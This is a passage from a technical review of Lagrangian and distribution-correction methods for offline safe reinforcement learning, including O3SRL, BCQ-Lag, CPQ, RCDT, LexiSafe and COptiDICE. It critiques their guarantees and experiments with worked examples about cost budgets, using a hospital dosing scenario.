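The first term is the offline learner's shortfall, which is how far its policy falls below the best possible one on the relabelled reward, given n logged transitions. With good coverage it typically shrinks as 1/√n, and more rounds do not reduce it. Chemingui and colleagues argue that one error rate can be used for all the relabelled rewards, because most measures of coverage depend little or not at all on the reward function. But the log must cover the good policies for each λ that comes up, including cautious policies that the physicians may rarely have followed.

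The second term is the multiplier player's average regret, which typically shrinks as 1/√T with a standard update rule, so extra computation can make it as small as one likes.

### Replacing the cost estimate with a bandit

Updating λ over a continuous range requires the gap between π_t's cost and the budget, so every round needs an off-policy evaluation, which the theorem assumes is exact. Suppose that in the two-policy example the evaluation estimates A's cost as 10 instead of 20 and everything else is correct. With a step size of 0.01, λ rises from 0.30 to 0.35 after a round of A and falls back after a round of B, so training selects A in half the rounds. The estimated average cost is then 5, equal to the budget, but the true average is 10, and running more rounds would not reveal the error.

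Chemingui and colleagues warn that evaluation errors can compound exponentially over the rounds, which seems too strong for this kind of algorithm. If every cost estimate is within δ of the truth, the average regret rises by at most λ_max·δ regardless of the number of rounds, and the bound of Le and colleagues also has no term that grows with the number of rounds. The complaint about computation is easier to accept, because the earlier algorithm needs two training runs and four evaluations in each round.

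O3SRL's alternative is to allow only K fixed values of λ and treat the choice among them as a *multi-armed bandit*. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines who sees only the payout of the machine just played. Each value of λ is an arm. An algorithm named EXP3 keeps a probability P(λ) for each arm and draws one at random. The offline learner trains on the log relabelled with that λ and returns a policy along with an estimate V of its value on the relabelled reward. EXP3 then multiplies the weight of the arm it used by

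$$\exp\!\left(-\,\frac{\eta\,V}{P(\lambda)}\right)$$

and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The minus sign is there because the multiplier player is minimising. Dividing by P(λ) makes up for the fact that rarely drawn arms get few updates.

Theorem 2 bounds the error of this version by a quantity of order

$$\varepsilon_{\text{offline}}(n)+\sqrt{\frac{K}{T}}+\frac{1}{K}$$

The middle term is EXP3's average regret, which increases with K because each arm gets fewer trials. The last term is the error from restricting λ to a grid. Setting K in proportion to T^{1/3} balances the two, so both shrink as T^{−1/3}. Halving this part of the error takes eight times as many rounds, compared with four times as many for a standard rule over continuous values. The full expression, in the appendix, also multiplies both terms by 1/(1 − γ). With five arms and γ = 0.99, the grid term alone is 20,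 while a reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted return of 100.

This solution has two problems. First, the theorem assumes that V has the right expected value, but V is the value of a new policy estimated from old data. Although the bandit removes the separate cost evaluation, estimating V this way is still off-policy evaluation. Second, the paper does not explain how the tested version computes V.

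The other problem is that the proof relies on EXP3's regret bound, which requires each round's payoffs to be fixed before the arm is drawn. Here the learner receives the arm first and trains a policy for it. Take the two-policy example with arms at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If training finds the best response every time, the values of V are 10, 6.25, 6.5, 7.75 and 9. EXP3 will eventually put most of its probability on 0.25, where V is lowest. The best response to 0.25 is A, so the averaged policy is then almost entirely A, with a cost near 20. This is far from an equilibrium, because a multiplier of 1 would lower A's score to −5. The proof would work if the policy were trained against the average multiplier under P instead of the one just drawn.

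### The tested version

The version used in the experiments takes further shortcuts. Training an offline learner to convergence in every round would take too long, so the learner continues from the previous round's policy and takes only M = 10 gradient steps before the next draw. To save memory, the algorithm returns the last policy instead of the average. It also clips and rescales the rewards and uses an uneven grid of multipliers. Neither theorem covers this version, since both assume a near-optimal policy in each round and apply to the average policy.

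Chemingui and colleagues ran it on simulated ball, car, drone and four-legged "ant" robots. In the Run tasks, the robot earns reward for speed along a corridor, and in the Circle tasks, for circling quickly inside a safe zone. They report a normalised reward, which rescales each task's return so that its lowest and highest reference returns become 0 and 1, and a normalised cost, the cost divided by the budget. Most results are averages over three training runs and twenty episodes per run.

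With a budget of 5, they compared two, five and ten arms on six tasks. The average reward over the six was 0.52, 0.55 and 0.55, and no average cost exceeded 0.28 of the budget. Two arms did surprisingly well, given that the only multipliers available were 0 and 5 and 1/K is at its largest. The small number of gradient steps probably explains this. A policy that moves only slightly between draws responds to the average of many recent multipliers, so drawing 5 a fifth of the time acts much like a constant λ of 1. If so, the shortcut brings the algorithm closer to what the proof of Theorem 2 requires.

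The test of M fits this explanation. With 100 gradient steps between draws, the average cost rose to 3.7 times the budget on DroneRun and 4.9 times on DroneCircle. In that many steps, the policy can move far towards the best response to one arm, so the last arm drawn strongly affects the policy the algorithm returns. With a single step between draws, the average cost on DroneRun was also slightly over budget, at 1.1 times.

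They then raised the budget on four tasks, with five arms. Each cell gives normalised reward, then normalised cost:

| Task | κ = 5 | κ = 20 | κ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.25, 0.00 | 0.26, 0.06 | 0.53, 0.71 |
| DroneRun | 0.32, 0.68 | 0.38, 0.41 | 0.38, 0.44 |
| BallCircle | 0.62, 0.06 | 0.69, 0.58 | 0.76, 0.64 |
| DroneCircle | 0.49, 0.23 | 0.53, 0.36 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Every average cost is within budget, and looser budgets generally bring more reward. But a user would deploy a single policy, and in some cases the cost varies widely between the three training runs. On DroneRun, the mean cost is 0.68 and the standard deviation is 1.18. Three non-negative numbers can have that mean and deviation only if one is about 2 and the other two are about 0, so one policy's cost was about twice its budget. By the same arithmetic, on BallRun at κ = 40, one run's cost was a little over twice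 the budget and the others' were almost zero.

Chemingui and colleagues' own comparison of grids suggests that the method relies on tuning for a particular budget, contrary to what they conclude from these results. The grid in the table depends on a formula that lowers the intermediate multipliers as the budget κ grows, to about 54% of their original values at κ = 40. With an evenly spaced grid that ignored the budget, the reward on DroneCircle was 0.46, 0.46 and 0.45 at the three budgets, and the cost was zero each time. Results on BallRun and BallCircle also hardly changed across budgets. Most of the response to a looser budget therefore seems to come from the formula. The bandit was supposed to find the right multiplier by itself, but on the even grid its choices stayed too cautious.

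An appendix also reports results on DroneCircle with λ fixed throughout training at each of five values. With κ = 40, the costs from the lowest λ to the highest were 2.27, 2.21, 1.88, 0.08 and 0 times the budget, so none of the five policies met the budget while using most of it. O3SRL did, with a cost of 34 and a reward of 0.65, compared with 0.52 for the best fixed value that met the budget. At κ = 5, O3SRL's reward was 0.49 against 0.47, a difference well within the variation between runs. The policy trained with λ = 0 had a cost of eighteen times that budget, so by complementary slackness an exact solution would have used all of it, but O3SRL left three quarters unused.

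Changing the offline learner made less difference. The main experiments used TD3+BC, which penalizes the policy for departing from the logged actions. Implicit Q-learning, which trains its critic without evaluating actions outside the log, also met the budget on all four Circle tasks, but its rewards were 0.03 to 0.08 lower.

### Does the cap matter?

Limiting λ to a bounded range can change the solution, although Chemingui and colleagues remark that any bounded range leaves the constrained problem equivalent. In the two-policy example, a cap of 0.2 makes the policy player pick A every time, and λ stays at the cap. This is an exact equilibrium on the capped range, because no policy scores higher than A at λ = 0.2 and no permitted λ lowers A's score further. The guarantee in Theorem 1 then holds with zero error for A, whose cost is four times the budget.

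The definition of an approximate equilibrium shows what the cap has to do. If the multiplier player can't gain more than ε by moving from λ̄ to λ_max, then

$$J_C(\bar\pi)-\kappa\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\lambda_{\max}-\lambdā}$$

where π̄ is the average policy. The theorem therefore limits overspending only to the extent that the average multiplier stays below the cap. If λ̄ is pressed against the cap, there is no limit at all.

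The paper's own experiments also contradict the remark. With a cap of 2 and a budget of 5, the average cost exceeded the budget on five of the eight tasks, by a factor of 7 on BallCircle, 8 on CarCircle and 13 on DroneCircle. With a cap of 5 or 10, it exceeded the budget on none. But the higher cap generally lowered the reward, from 0.49 to 0.37 on DroneCircle and from 0.33 to 0.20 on AntRun.

Chemingui and colleagues chose a cap of 5 after seeing such results, which came from running the policies in a simulator. They object to a fixed λ because choosing one typically requires access to the environment or to online validation data, but the same objection applies to choosing the cap. A hospital with only logged data would have to guess how high λ* might be, and a high guess is safer but sacrifices some reward.

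## Multipliers inside offline actor-critic training

O3SRL leaves the offline learner as it is and changes only the reward it trains on. A more common approach puts the multiplier inside the learner's loss function and updates the multiplier and the learner together on small random batches from the log. The learner is usually an *actor-critic* method, which trains critics alongside a policy network, the actor.

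Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe this approach as naive and then argue against it. Liu and colleagues include two versions in their benchmark, BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag, which add a multiplier to the offline learners BCQ and BEAR.

### One training step

Each step begins with a batch of logged transitions (s, a, r, c, s′). The program then makes four small updates:

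1. It applies the Bellman update to the reward critic Q_R, using the current policy's action in s′.
2. It does the same for the cost critic Q_C, with c in place of r.
3. It adjusts the policy to lower the batch average of −Q_R(s, a_π) + λQ_C(s, a_π), where a_π is the policy's own action in the logged state s, while keeping the policy near the data.
4. It applies the usual multiplier update, with the batch average of Q_C(s, a_π) in place of the policy's true cost.

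The budget κ appears only in the λ step, because the term λκ is the same for every policy.

Liu and colleagues replace the last step with the PID update of Stooke and colleagues, which they also use in FSRL, their library for training safe policies online. The PID update and the step it replaces both need a current estimate of the policy's cost.

The batch algorithm of Le, Voloshin and Yue trained a fresh cost critic for each new policy. Here, a single cost critic is trained alongside a policy that changes at every step, so its predictions always lag somewhat behind. Training uses these predictions both to steer the policy away from high-cost actions and to adjust the multiplier based on whether the policy is within budget, so an error in the critic affects both updates.

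### How BCQ and BEAR stay near the data

BCQ comes from the 2018 paper that named extrapolation error. It trains a generative model to imitate the behaviour policy and so propose, for any state, actions like those in the log. A second network shifts each proposal slightly towards higher predicted value. The *bcq* module in Tianshou, an open-source reinforcement learning library, keeps these two networks separate.

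This puts a hard limit on how far λ can change the policy's actions. Suppose the generative model proposes between 4 and 6 units of insulin for a patient, and the second network can shift a dose by at most 0.2 units. The policy will then give at least 3.8 units, however large λ is.

BEAR lets the policy network choose any action but penalises it for differing from the behaviour policy. The measure is the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, which compares two sets of sampled actions:

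$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(a,a')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)]+\mathbb{E}[k(b,b')]$$

Here a and a′ come from the learned policy, b and b′ from the behaviour policy, and k is a similarity score that is high for nearly identical actions. If the two policies are the same, the three terms cancel. If their actions are very dissimilar, the middle term is close to zero and the discrepancy is large.

Xu and colleagues object that the budget and the closeness limit may be impossible to satisfy together, for example on a ward where recorded stays exceed the budget on average. Removing unsafe trajectories before training would resolve the conflict but also discard many high-reward transitions. They prefer a learner that combines good stretches from both safe and unsafe trajectories.

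The conflict can also keep the multiplier from converging. Suppose that every policy within the closeness limit has a predicted cost of at least 8, and κ is 5. Then λ rises by at least 3η at every step. Eventually the reward has almost no effect on the policy update, yet the policy is still over budget. Slater's condition must therefore hold among the policies within the closeness limit, even if a safe policy exists outside it.

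### When the cost critic is wrong

In the two-policy example, A returns 10 at a cost of 20, B returns 4 at no cost, and the budget is 5. When the evaluation estimated A's cost at half its true value, the true average cost was 10, twice the budget. Only the λ step used this wrong estimate, and λ stayed near its correct value of 0.3.

A cost critic that predicts 10 for A misleads the policy update as well. A's predicted score is now 10 − 5λ and B's is 4 + 5λ, so they tie at λ = 0.6. Training again uses A half the time, and every number available during training indicates success. Other errors in the prediction for A give these results:

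| Predicted cost of A | Final λ | Share of A | Predicted average cost | True average cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 20 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 1/2 | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| 20 (correct) | 0.3 | 1/4 | 5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 40 | 0.15 | 1/8 | 5 | 2.5 | 4.75 |

In the second row, λ is twice its correct value, but the policy is less safe. A high multiplier is therefore poor evidence that the policy is cautious. It may only mean that the critic's predictions are too low.

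The multiplier corrects part of the error. When A's predicted cost is half its true cost, λ = 0.6 gives a penalty of 0.3 per unit of true cost, which is the correct penalty. But the λ update compares the budget with predicted cost, so the policy can incur two units of true cost for every unit of budget.

The first row is different because A's predicted cost is below the budget, so the multiplier falls to zero and A incurs no penalty. Liu and colleagues say the critic-based methods in their benchmark swing between recklessness and excessive caution because underestimated costs lead to negligible penalties and overestimated costs make the policy too conservative. They add that a small critic bias rarely matters much in ordinary offline learning, where there is no threshold to cross.

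Errors confined to particular actions are worse than a uniform error. Suppose a policy C relies on actions missing from the log and has a return of 9 and a true cost of 20, but the critic predicts a cost of 0. C then scores higher than B at every λ, and higher than A whenever λ is above 0.05. Training settles on C three quarters of the time and A the rest, with a predicted cost of 5 and a true cost of 20. Raising λ further would only replace A with C, which is just as dangerous, and no multiplier would make training choose B.

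Because policy updates tend to move toward actions with such errors, restricting the policy to actions near the data improves safety here more than λ can. A method could also correct the critic by raising its cost estimates for actions far from the data.

### Constraints Penalized Q-learning

Xu and colleagues take that approach in Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ). CPQ first trains a *variational autoencoder* on the log. This network encodes each action, given the state, as a distribution over short numerical codes. For familiar actions, this distribution should stay close to a standard bell curve. CPQ samples several actions from the current policy in each logged state and marks an action as out-of-distribution if its code distribution is further from that curve than a threshold d.

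Its cost critic then minimises

$$\text{(Bellman error)}\ -\ \alpha\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Q_C(s,a_{\text{out}})]-1.5\,\kappa\bigr)$$

where a_out stands for the marked actions. The Bellman error keeps predictions for logged actions in line with recorded costs, and the other term pushes up the predicted costs of marked actions. The weight α rises while their average is below 1.5 times the budget and falls once it is above.

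The reward critic also changes. Its new target is

$$r+\gamma\,\mathbf{1}\bigl[Q_C(s',a')\le\kappa\bigr]\,Q_R(s',a')$$

The bracket equals 1 if the predicted cost of the next action is within the budget and 0 otherwise, so value passes back to earlier decisions only through actions predicted to be safe. The policy maximises the reward critic multiplied by the same kind of bracket, so its objective is zero for any action predicted to be unsafe.

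CPQ is related to Lagrangian methods because α is a multiplier, and Xu and colleagues call it one. But α enforces a condition on the critic, which must predict high costs for unfamiliar actions. CPQ has no equivalent of λ, which weights the policy's cost. Xu and colleagues tried maximising Q_R − λQ_C with the altered cost critic, but report that it did not work well in preliminary experiments. They note that the inflated cost predictions can extend to ordinary actions near the edge of the data. A λ update that averaged such predictions would respond to costs that no policy would incur.

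Replacing the multiplier with a cut-off changes the problem. In the two-policy example, even a perfect critic would give A a value of zero, because its cost of 20 exceeds the cut-off of 5. CPQ would choose B and earn 4, although the constrained problem allows 5.5. The cut-off also applies to each state separately, so low costs for easy patients can't offset a higher cost for a difficult one. If a very ill patient will have at least six dangerous hours under any treatment, every action has a value of zero, so the policy isn't trained to choose six hours over thirty.

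Predictions near the budget matter a great deal because an action with a predicted cost of 4.9 keeps all of its reward value, while one with 5.1 loses all of it. The rule also assumes, as Xu and colleagues state, that rewards are never negative. Otherwise, a safe action worth −3 would rank below an unsafe one worth 0.

Inflated cost predictions can also spread to earlier actions in the log. With κ = 5, CPQ raises the predicted cost of a marked action to about 7.5. While the policy still chooses that action, its inflated cost enters the Bellman target of the step before, and then those of earlier steps. With γ = 0.99 and no other costs, the prediction remains above 5 for forty steps back, so one unfamiliar action could make dozens of harmless logged actions before it look unsafe. Xu and colleagues say that a suitable α leaves predictions for familiar actions unchanged, but the Bellman update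 does not guarantee this as long as the policy keeps choosing marked actions.

The results of Liu and colleagues partly fit this worry. On simulated driving tasks, CPQ had almost no cost and very little reward. But on tasks where a robot must reach the right button, it earned high rewards at several times the permitted cost. An autoencoder that fails to mark unfamiliar actions would leave the cost critic as exploitable as before, though they did not test whether this happened.

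### An adaptive penalty in a sequence model

Some offline methods train the policy by imitation rather than by maximising a critic. The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) is a sequence model, like those used for language. It predicts the next action from recent states and actions and from the remaining return and cost. In training, these two numbers come from the rest of the logged trajectory. At deployment, the user sets their initial values, such as a return of 300 and a cost of 10, and the program subtracts each reward and cost as it occurs. The user can therefore try different cost budgets without retraining the model.

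Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, analyse how far the outcome can depart from the request. Their bound is proportional to

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_F}+2\right)H^2$$

where H is the length of an episode, ε is the probability that a step turns out differently from a fixed rule, and α_F is the smallest share of logged trajectories, from any starting state, that achieved the requested combination. If one trajectory in a thousand did so and H is 200, the expression is below 1 only when ε is under about one in forty million. The printed inequality for cost also runs in the less useful direction. It limits how far the actual cost can fall below the request, whereas a safety guarantee would limit how far it can rise above it.

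Since rare combinations are unreliable to request, Bai and colleagues change the training. Their method, RCDT, minimises

$$-\sum_{\tau}W_\tau\sum_t\log\pi(a_t\mid\cdot)\ -\ \nu\,\mathbb{E}[Q_R]\ +\ \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[Q_C]$$

The first term is imitation, weighted by W_τ, which rises with a trajectory's return and drops once the trajectory's cost passes a reference limit. The second term favours actions with high predicted reward, and the third penalises predicted cost. The λ step is the same as in BCQ-Lag, with Q_C averaged over the model's own actions in a stretch of logged states.

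Bai and colleagues call λ an adaptive regularisation coefficient rather than an exact multiplier, and κ a reference level for training. That seems right, because the model will later run under several budgets, while κ is fixed for each dataset. The requests in the λ step are also those that the logged trajectories happened to fulfil. If half of them correspond to a remaining cost of 5 and half to 40, and the model complies with both, the average is 22.5. With κ = 20, λ will rise, although the model does exactly what a user with a budget of 5 would ask. With κ = 25, λ will fall, but we can't tell from this whether the model meets either request.

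In their comparison, RCDT had lower average costs and higher average rewards than CDT in all three groups of tasks. But RCDT adds three things to CDT at once, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement is due to λ.

### Where the λ step gets its cost

BCQ-Lag and RCDT at least evaluate the learned policy's own actions when they update λ. Two other methods from 2026, as printed, do not.

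Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LexiSafe*, put safety before reward. Their single-cost method, LexiSafe-SC, makes two policy updates in every training step, one to reduce cost and one to increase reward. Both imitate logged actions, giving more weight to those that the critics rate better than usual for their state. In the reward update, the weight of an action is

$$\exp\bigl(\beta_r A_R(s,a)-\lambda A_C(s,a)\bigr)$$

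where A_R and A_C are the action's predicted reward and cost relative to what is usual in that state, and β_r controls how strongly reward counts. The multiplier is supposed to stop the reward update from undoing the cost update. It moves by 0.0001 times the difference between an estimated cost Ĉ and the budget.

Yang and colleagues describe Ĉ as an "unbiased estimate" of the learned policy's expected cost and say it can be calculated from a random batch of the dataset. But the behaviour policy produced the dataset, so the average cost of randomly drawn logged trajectories is an unbiased estimate of the behaviour policy's expected cost. It is also an unbiased estimate for the learned policy only if the two policies have the same expected cost.

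If the implementation follows that description, λ does not respond to the learned policy. Suppose the ward's log averages five dangerous hours per stay and the budget is two. Then λ rises by about 0.0003 per step and is near 30 after 100,000 steps, even if the learned policy has been perfectly safe since the start. If the log averages one and a half hours, λ falls to zero and stays there, even if the learned policy averages ten. Yang and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, which is inferred from the published formulas.

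"Calculating from a batch" could also mean averaging a cost critic's predictions over the batch, as LexiSafe's version for several costs does. This would not help, because LexiSafe trains its cost critics only on logged actions, regardless of the current policy. It also biases their predictions towards higher costs. If half the logged actions in a state lead to a cost of 20 and half to 0, LexiSafe's setting of 0.7 gives a prediction of 14. The λ step would use 14 whether the learned policy always took the safe action or never did.

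The method may still produce safe policies, since the cost update works without λ. In the paper's main comparison, LexiSafe-SC's average cost was within budget on all twelve tasks. The implementation may also differ from the text, since the printed loss for the reward update lacks a minus sign and would make good actions less likely.

*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar step. Its program decides whether to repair a fault in a cloud service automatically, call an engineer, wait, or do nothing. A repair that fails or makes things worse has a cost of 1, and the budget is a rate of 0.10. In each training step, the printed algorithm averages the recorded costs in a batch, subtracts the budget to get a violation ĉ, and adds ηĉ to λ.

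Here too, the average describes the operators who produced the log. A policy trained to copy them had a false repair rate of 0.180, so the logged rate is probably well above 0.10 and λ would rise throughout training. The algorithm also adds λĉ to the loss of the network that ranks actions, but ĉ consists of recorded costs and a constant, so its gradient with respect to the network's parameters is zero. As printed, λ therefore does not depend on the learned policy or affect it. Dai and colleagues do not say this either; it is another inference from their pseudocode.

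Their results suggest that the program they ran was different in some way. When they tightened the budget from 0.20 to 0.05, the false repair rate fell from 0.162 to 0.078 and the share of cases passed to engineers rose from 18.4% to 48.2%. An inert multiplier could not have caused that. Either the code computes the violation differently, or the budget is also used elsewhere, perhaps to set the thresholds of a separate filter that rejects risky repairs at run time. The false repair rates at budgets of 0.05 and 0.10 were still over the limit, at 0.078 and 0.112.

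To check whether a multiplier enforces a budget on the learned policy, one can replace that policy with one that always takes the most dangerous available action, retrain any critic that depends on the policy, and recompute the input to the λ step. If the input stays the same, the multiplier is not enforcing a budget on the policy.

An update like BCQ-Lag's should pass this test, but the published formulas for it contain a subtler mismatch. Xu and colleagues define the budget as a limit on total cost from the start of an episode, yet their naive method averages the cost critic over all logged states, as Bai and colleagues do in RCDT. Most logged states come partway through an episode, when part of the cost has already been incurred.

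Without discounting, a policy with a cost of 1 at each of twenty steps has a total cost of 20, but its remaining cost, averaged over those steps, is only 10.5. With a budget of 12, using this average would lower λ even though the policy is 8 units over budget. An implementation can avoid this by averaging the critic's predictions over starting states only, as Le, Voloshin and Yue do. The λ step then has the right target, and the remaining error is the critic's own.

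## Estimating and bounding the cost of a policy that was never run

In actor-critic training, an error in the cost critic distorts the updates to both the policy and the multiplier. A second family of Lagrangian methods has no cost critic. These methods calculate how often the new policy should visit each state and take each action there, then derive a policy with those frequencies.

### Optimising visits

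The unknown in these methods is the occupancy measure, which most papers in this family call the *stationary distribution*:

$$d^{\pi}(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a)$$

The log has a distribution of its own, d^D(s, a), which is the share of recorded transitions with that state and action. The *stationary distribution correction* is the ratio of the two, w(s, a) = d^π(s, a)/d^D(s, a). If the new policy would give six units to a patient in a certain state three times as often as that combination appears in the log, w is 3. Averages over the log, weighted by w, then give both totals:

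$$(1-\gamma)J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[w\,r],\qquad (1-\gamma)J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[w\,c]$$

Reweighting whole stays multiplies twenty ratios for twenty decisions, whereas here each transition has a single ratio. The gain depends on how much history the state must include. If glucose crashes only after twenty higher doses in a row, the state must include the number of doses so far, and the ratio for the last state is again over 3,000. If the current glucose reading is enough to predict what happens next, many different stays pass through the same states, and the ratios can be much smaller.

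Since return and cost are both linear in d, the constrained problem is a linear program:

$$\max_{d\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le(1-\gamma)\kappa$$

It also needs one equation per state, so that d describes visits some policy could actually produce:

$$\sum_{b}d(x,b)\;-\;\gamma\sum_{s,a}T(x\mid s,a)\,d(s,a)\;=\;(1-\gamma)\,p_0(x)\qquad\text{for every state }x$$

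p₀ is the distribution of starting states, and T(x | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state x. The equation requires visits to each state to equal the episodes that start there plus the transitions into it. Each constraint in a linear program has a multiplier in the dual. The budget's multiplier is λ, and the flow equation for state s has the multiplier ν(s), which acts as an estimate of the value of being in that state.

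### COptiDICE

Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, turned this program into an offline algorithm. They subtract a penalty for departing from the log:

$$\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,r(s,a)-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\!\left[f\bigl(w(s,a)\bigr)\right]$$

The function f is strictly convex with f(1) = 0, and α sets how strongly the penalty counts. Because of the penalty, the best w for any given multipliers has a formula. With f(w) = (w − 1)²/2, it is

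$$w(s,a)=\max\!\left(0,\ 1+\frac{e(s,a)}{\alpha}\right),\qquad e(s,a)=r-\lambda c+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')]-\nu(s)$$

The quantity e measures how much better an action is than its state's value, after subtracting λ times the action's cost. Good actions get ratios above 1, bad ones below 1, and sufficiently bad ones zero.

Suppose a problem has a single decision, between A (return 10, cost 20) and B (return 4, no cost) from the earlier example. Each action makes up half the log, and the budget is again 5. With α = 1, the solution is λ = 0.35 and ν = 3.5. Then e is −0.5 for A and 0.5 for B, so the ratios are 0.5 and 1.5. The new policy picks A a quarter of the time, and the weighted average cost is 5. As λ rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the share of A falls steadily from 1 to 0, so the penalty removes the jump between A and B, much as an entropy bonus does.

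If A made up only 1% of the log, the same penalty would limit the policy to choosing A about 7% of the time, even with no cost budget. The method's pessimism applies to A because it is rare in the log, whether or not it is dangerous.

Substituting the formula for w leaves one convex minimisation over ν and λ. Lee and colleagues contrast this with actor-critic methods, which train an actor, a critic and a multiplier against three different objectives. In practice a neural network represents ν, so the problem is no longer convex in the parameters being trained. The program also replaces the expectation over next states with the single next state in the log, which is exact only if transitions are deterministic. They often are in robot simulators, but not in patients.

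The multiplier follows the usual rule, except that it compares the weighted average of logged costs with (1 − γ)κ.

### From a plain estimate to an upper bound

Lee and colleagues found that this version often broke the budget. They explain that errors in estimated reward may do little harm as long as better actions still rank above worse ones, whereas the budget depends on the absolute level of cost. COptiDICE proper therefore replaces the estimate with a deliberately high one. It looks for the reweighting p̃ of the logged transitions that makes the policy appear most costly:

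$$\max_{\tilde p}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}[w\,c]\quad\text{such that}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p\,\|\,d^D)\le\varepsilon$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures how far p̃ differs from the log. The reweighted data must also satisfy the flow equations. This problem also reduces to a single minimisation that uses only logged samples, and the multiplier update then compares the result with the budget.

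Suppose there is one decision, w is 1 throughout, and a quarter of the recorded patients are fragile. Each fragile patient has a cost of 20, and the rest have none, so the plain estimate is 5. With ε = 0.01, the reweighting can raise the fragile share to about 31%, which gives a bound of 6.3. With ε = 0.1, the share reaches 46% and the bound is 9.1. A hospital with a budget of 5 would have to find a policy safe enough to bring the bound down to 5.

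COptiDICE's "upper bound" has a weaker guarantee than the name suggests. It is adapted from CoinDICE, an earlier method for computing confidence intervals. CoinDICE's intervals reach their stated confidence as the log grows, provided ε shrinks in proportion to one over the number of samples. CoinDICE also optimises over w, whereas COptiDICE holds w at its current value and leaves the choice of ε to the user. COptiDICE also estimates the bound from small batches, which makes the estimate too low on average because the formula takes the logarithm of an average.

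A more basic limit is that the reweighting can make recorded harms more frequent but can't add unrecorded ones. If no stay in the log includes a dangerous hour, the bound is zero for every ε, even if the new policy would cause a crash in one stay out of a thousand.

### Recovering a policy

The ratios describe visits, so the ward's dosing rule still has to be derived from them. With few states and actions, the policy's probability for each action in a state is proportional to d^D(s, a)w(s, a). For continuous doses, Lee and colleagues train a policy network to imitate the log, weighting each recorded action by w. The network outputs a mixture of several bell curves, so it can favor both low and high doses without favoring the doses in between.

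After this step the cost estimate may no longer hold, because it applies to the visits described by w, while the hospital deploys the imitation. In *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025) show this failure in a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies. Exact extraction from the estimated ratios gives the optimal policy, as would imitation with unlimited data, but imitation from a finite sample picks the worse policy with constant probability. The network also gets no training in a state where every recorded action has a ratio of zero.

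### Results with and without the bound

The first experiment used 10,000 small, randomly generated problems, each with a cost limit of 0.1 and a log of between 10 and 2,000 trajectories. When the behaviour policy had a cost of 0.09, COptiDICE without the bound improved on that policy's reward and kept to the limit better than a method that fitted a model to the log and solved it exactly. Staying near the data did not ensure compliance, however, and adding the bound made compliance much stricter. When the behaviour policy had a cost of 0.11, only the version with the bound generally met the limit, though it earned less reward when the log was very small. These results are averages over the random problems, so they don't show how often an individual policy exceeded the limit.

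Lee and colleagues then tested the method on simulated robots, using logs in which 80% of trajectories met the constraint. The method frequently violated the constraint without the bound and did so less often with it. With the bound, reward was also well above that of plain imitation, and a larger ε gave more cautious policies. The same ordering held on a walking robot when only half or a fifth of the trajectories were safe. But Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025) later ran COptiDICE on the benchmark of Liu and colleagues in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, and its average cost was over budget in all three groups of tasks.

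### A faster method that loses the cost estimate

Methods in this family used to perform worse than others on large problems without constraints. Later versions closed the gap by ignoring the part of the gradient that comes from ν at the next state. Kim and colleagues prove that, with this change, w becomes the ratio of action probabilities, π(a|s)/π_β(a|s), and no longer reflects how often the new policy reaches each state.

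Making the action ratios average to 1 within every state is good enough for choosing actions, and even helps, because no state is left with a ratio of zero for every action. But it is badly wrong for estimating cost. Suppose patients in the log spend 10% of their hours in a dangerous state, and the new policy would keep them there 40% of the time. Each hour in that state costs 1, whatever the dose, and every other hour costs 0. Because the ratios average to 1 within every state, the estimated cost is 0.1 per hour, the same as in the log, while the true cost is 0.4. A multiplier that relies on this estimate will be too low for any policy that is dangerous because of the states it leads to.

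Kim and colleagues repair the estimate with a second optimisation, which uses the flow equations to find the missing ratio of state visits and multiplies it by the action ratio. They tested the repair on return, which has the same form as cost. On three simulated robots, the typical error fell from 91 to 21, from 88 to 26 and from 112 to 9. Their algorithm, CORSDICE, uses the repaired cost estimate to set its multiplier and adds no safety margin.

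### Pessimism with a proof

In *Offline Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning via Pessimistic Dual Value Iteration*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use a different method to get a high cost estimate and prove how well it works. Their algorithm, PEDI, treats every objective as a cost. It counts missed reward as a cost, so a high estimate of that cost is a low estimate of reward.

PEDI first estimates the transition probabilities and costs from the log. It also computes an error allowance for every state and action, large where data is thin, such that all the true values lie within their allowances with high probability. Each round then has two parts:

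1. Working backwards from the last step, PEDI predicts the total of each cost and adds the allowances. It caps each prediction at the highest total that could still occur, and picks the action with the lowest weighted sum of predictions.
2. It adjusts the weights by *dual ascent*, using the pessimistic totals. In a problem with ordinary budgets, the objective reduces to the Lagrangian, so a pessimistic cost above the budget raises λ.

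After K rounds, the algorithm returns the uniform mixture of the policies it found.

If a dose has never been recorded in some state, its allowance raises the prediction to the cap. At hour 10 of a 24-hour stay, PEDI would predict 15 dangerous hours from such a dose. COptiDICE's bound has no equivalent, because it only reweights the logged data. When the allowances cover the prediction errors, the pessimistic total is an upper bound on the mixture's cost, so if that total is within the budget, the mixture's cost is too.

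The main theorem bounds the loss on the main objective by

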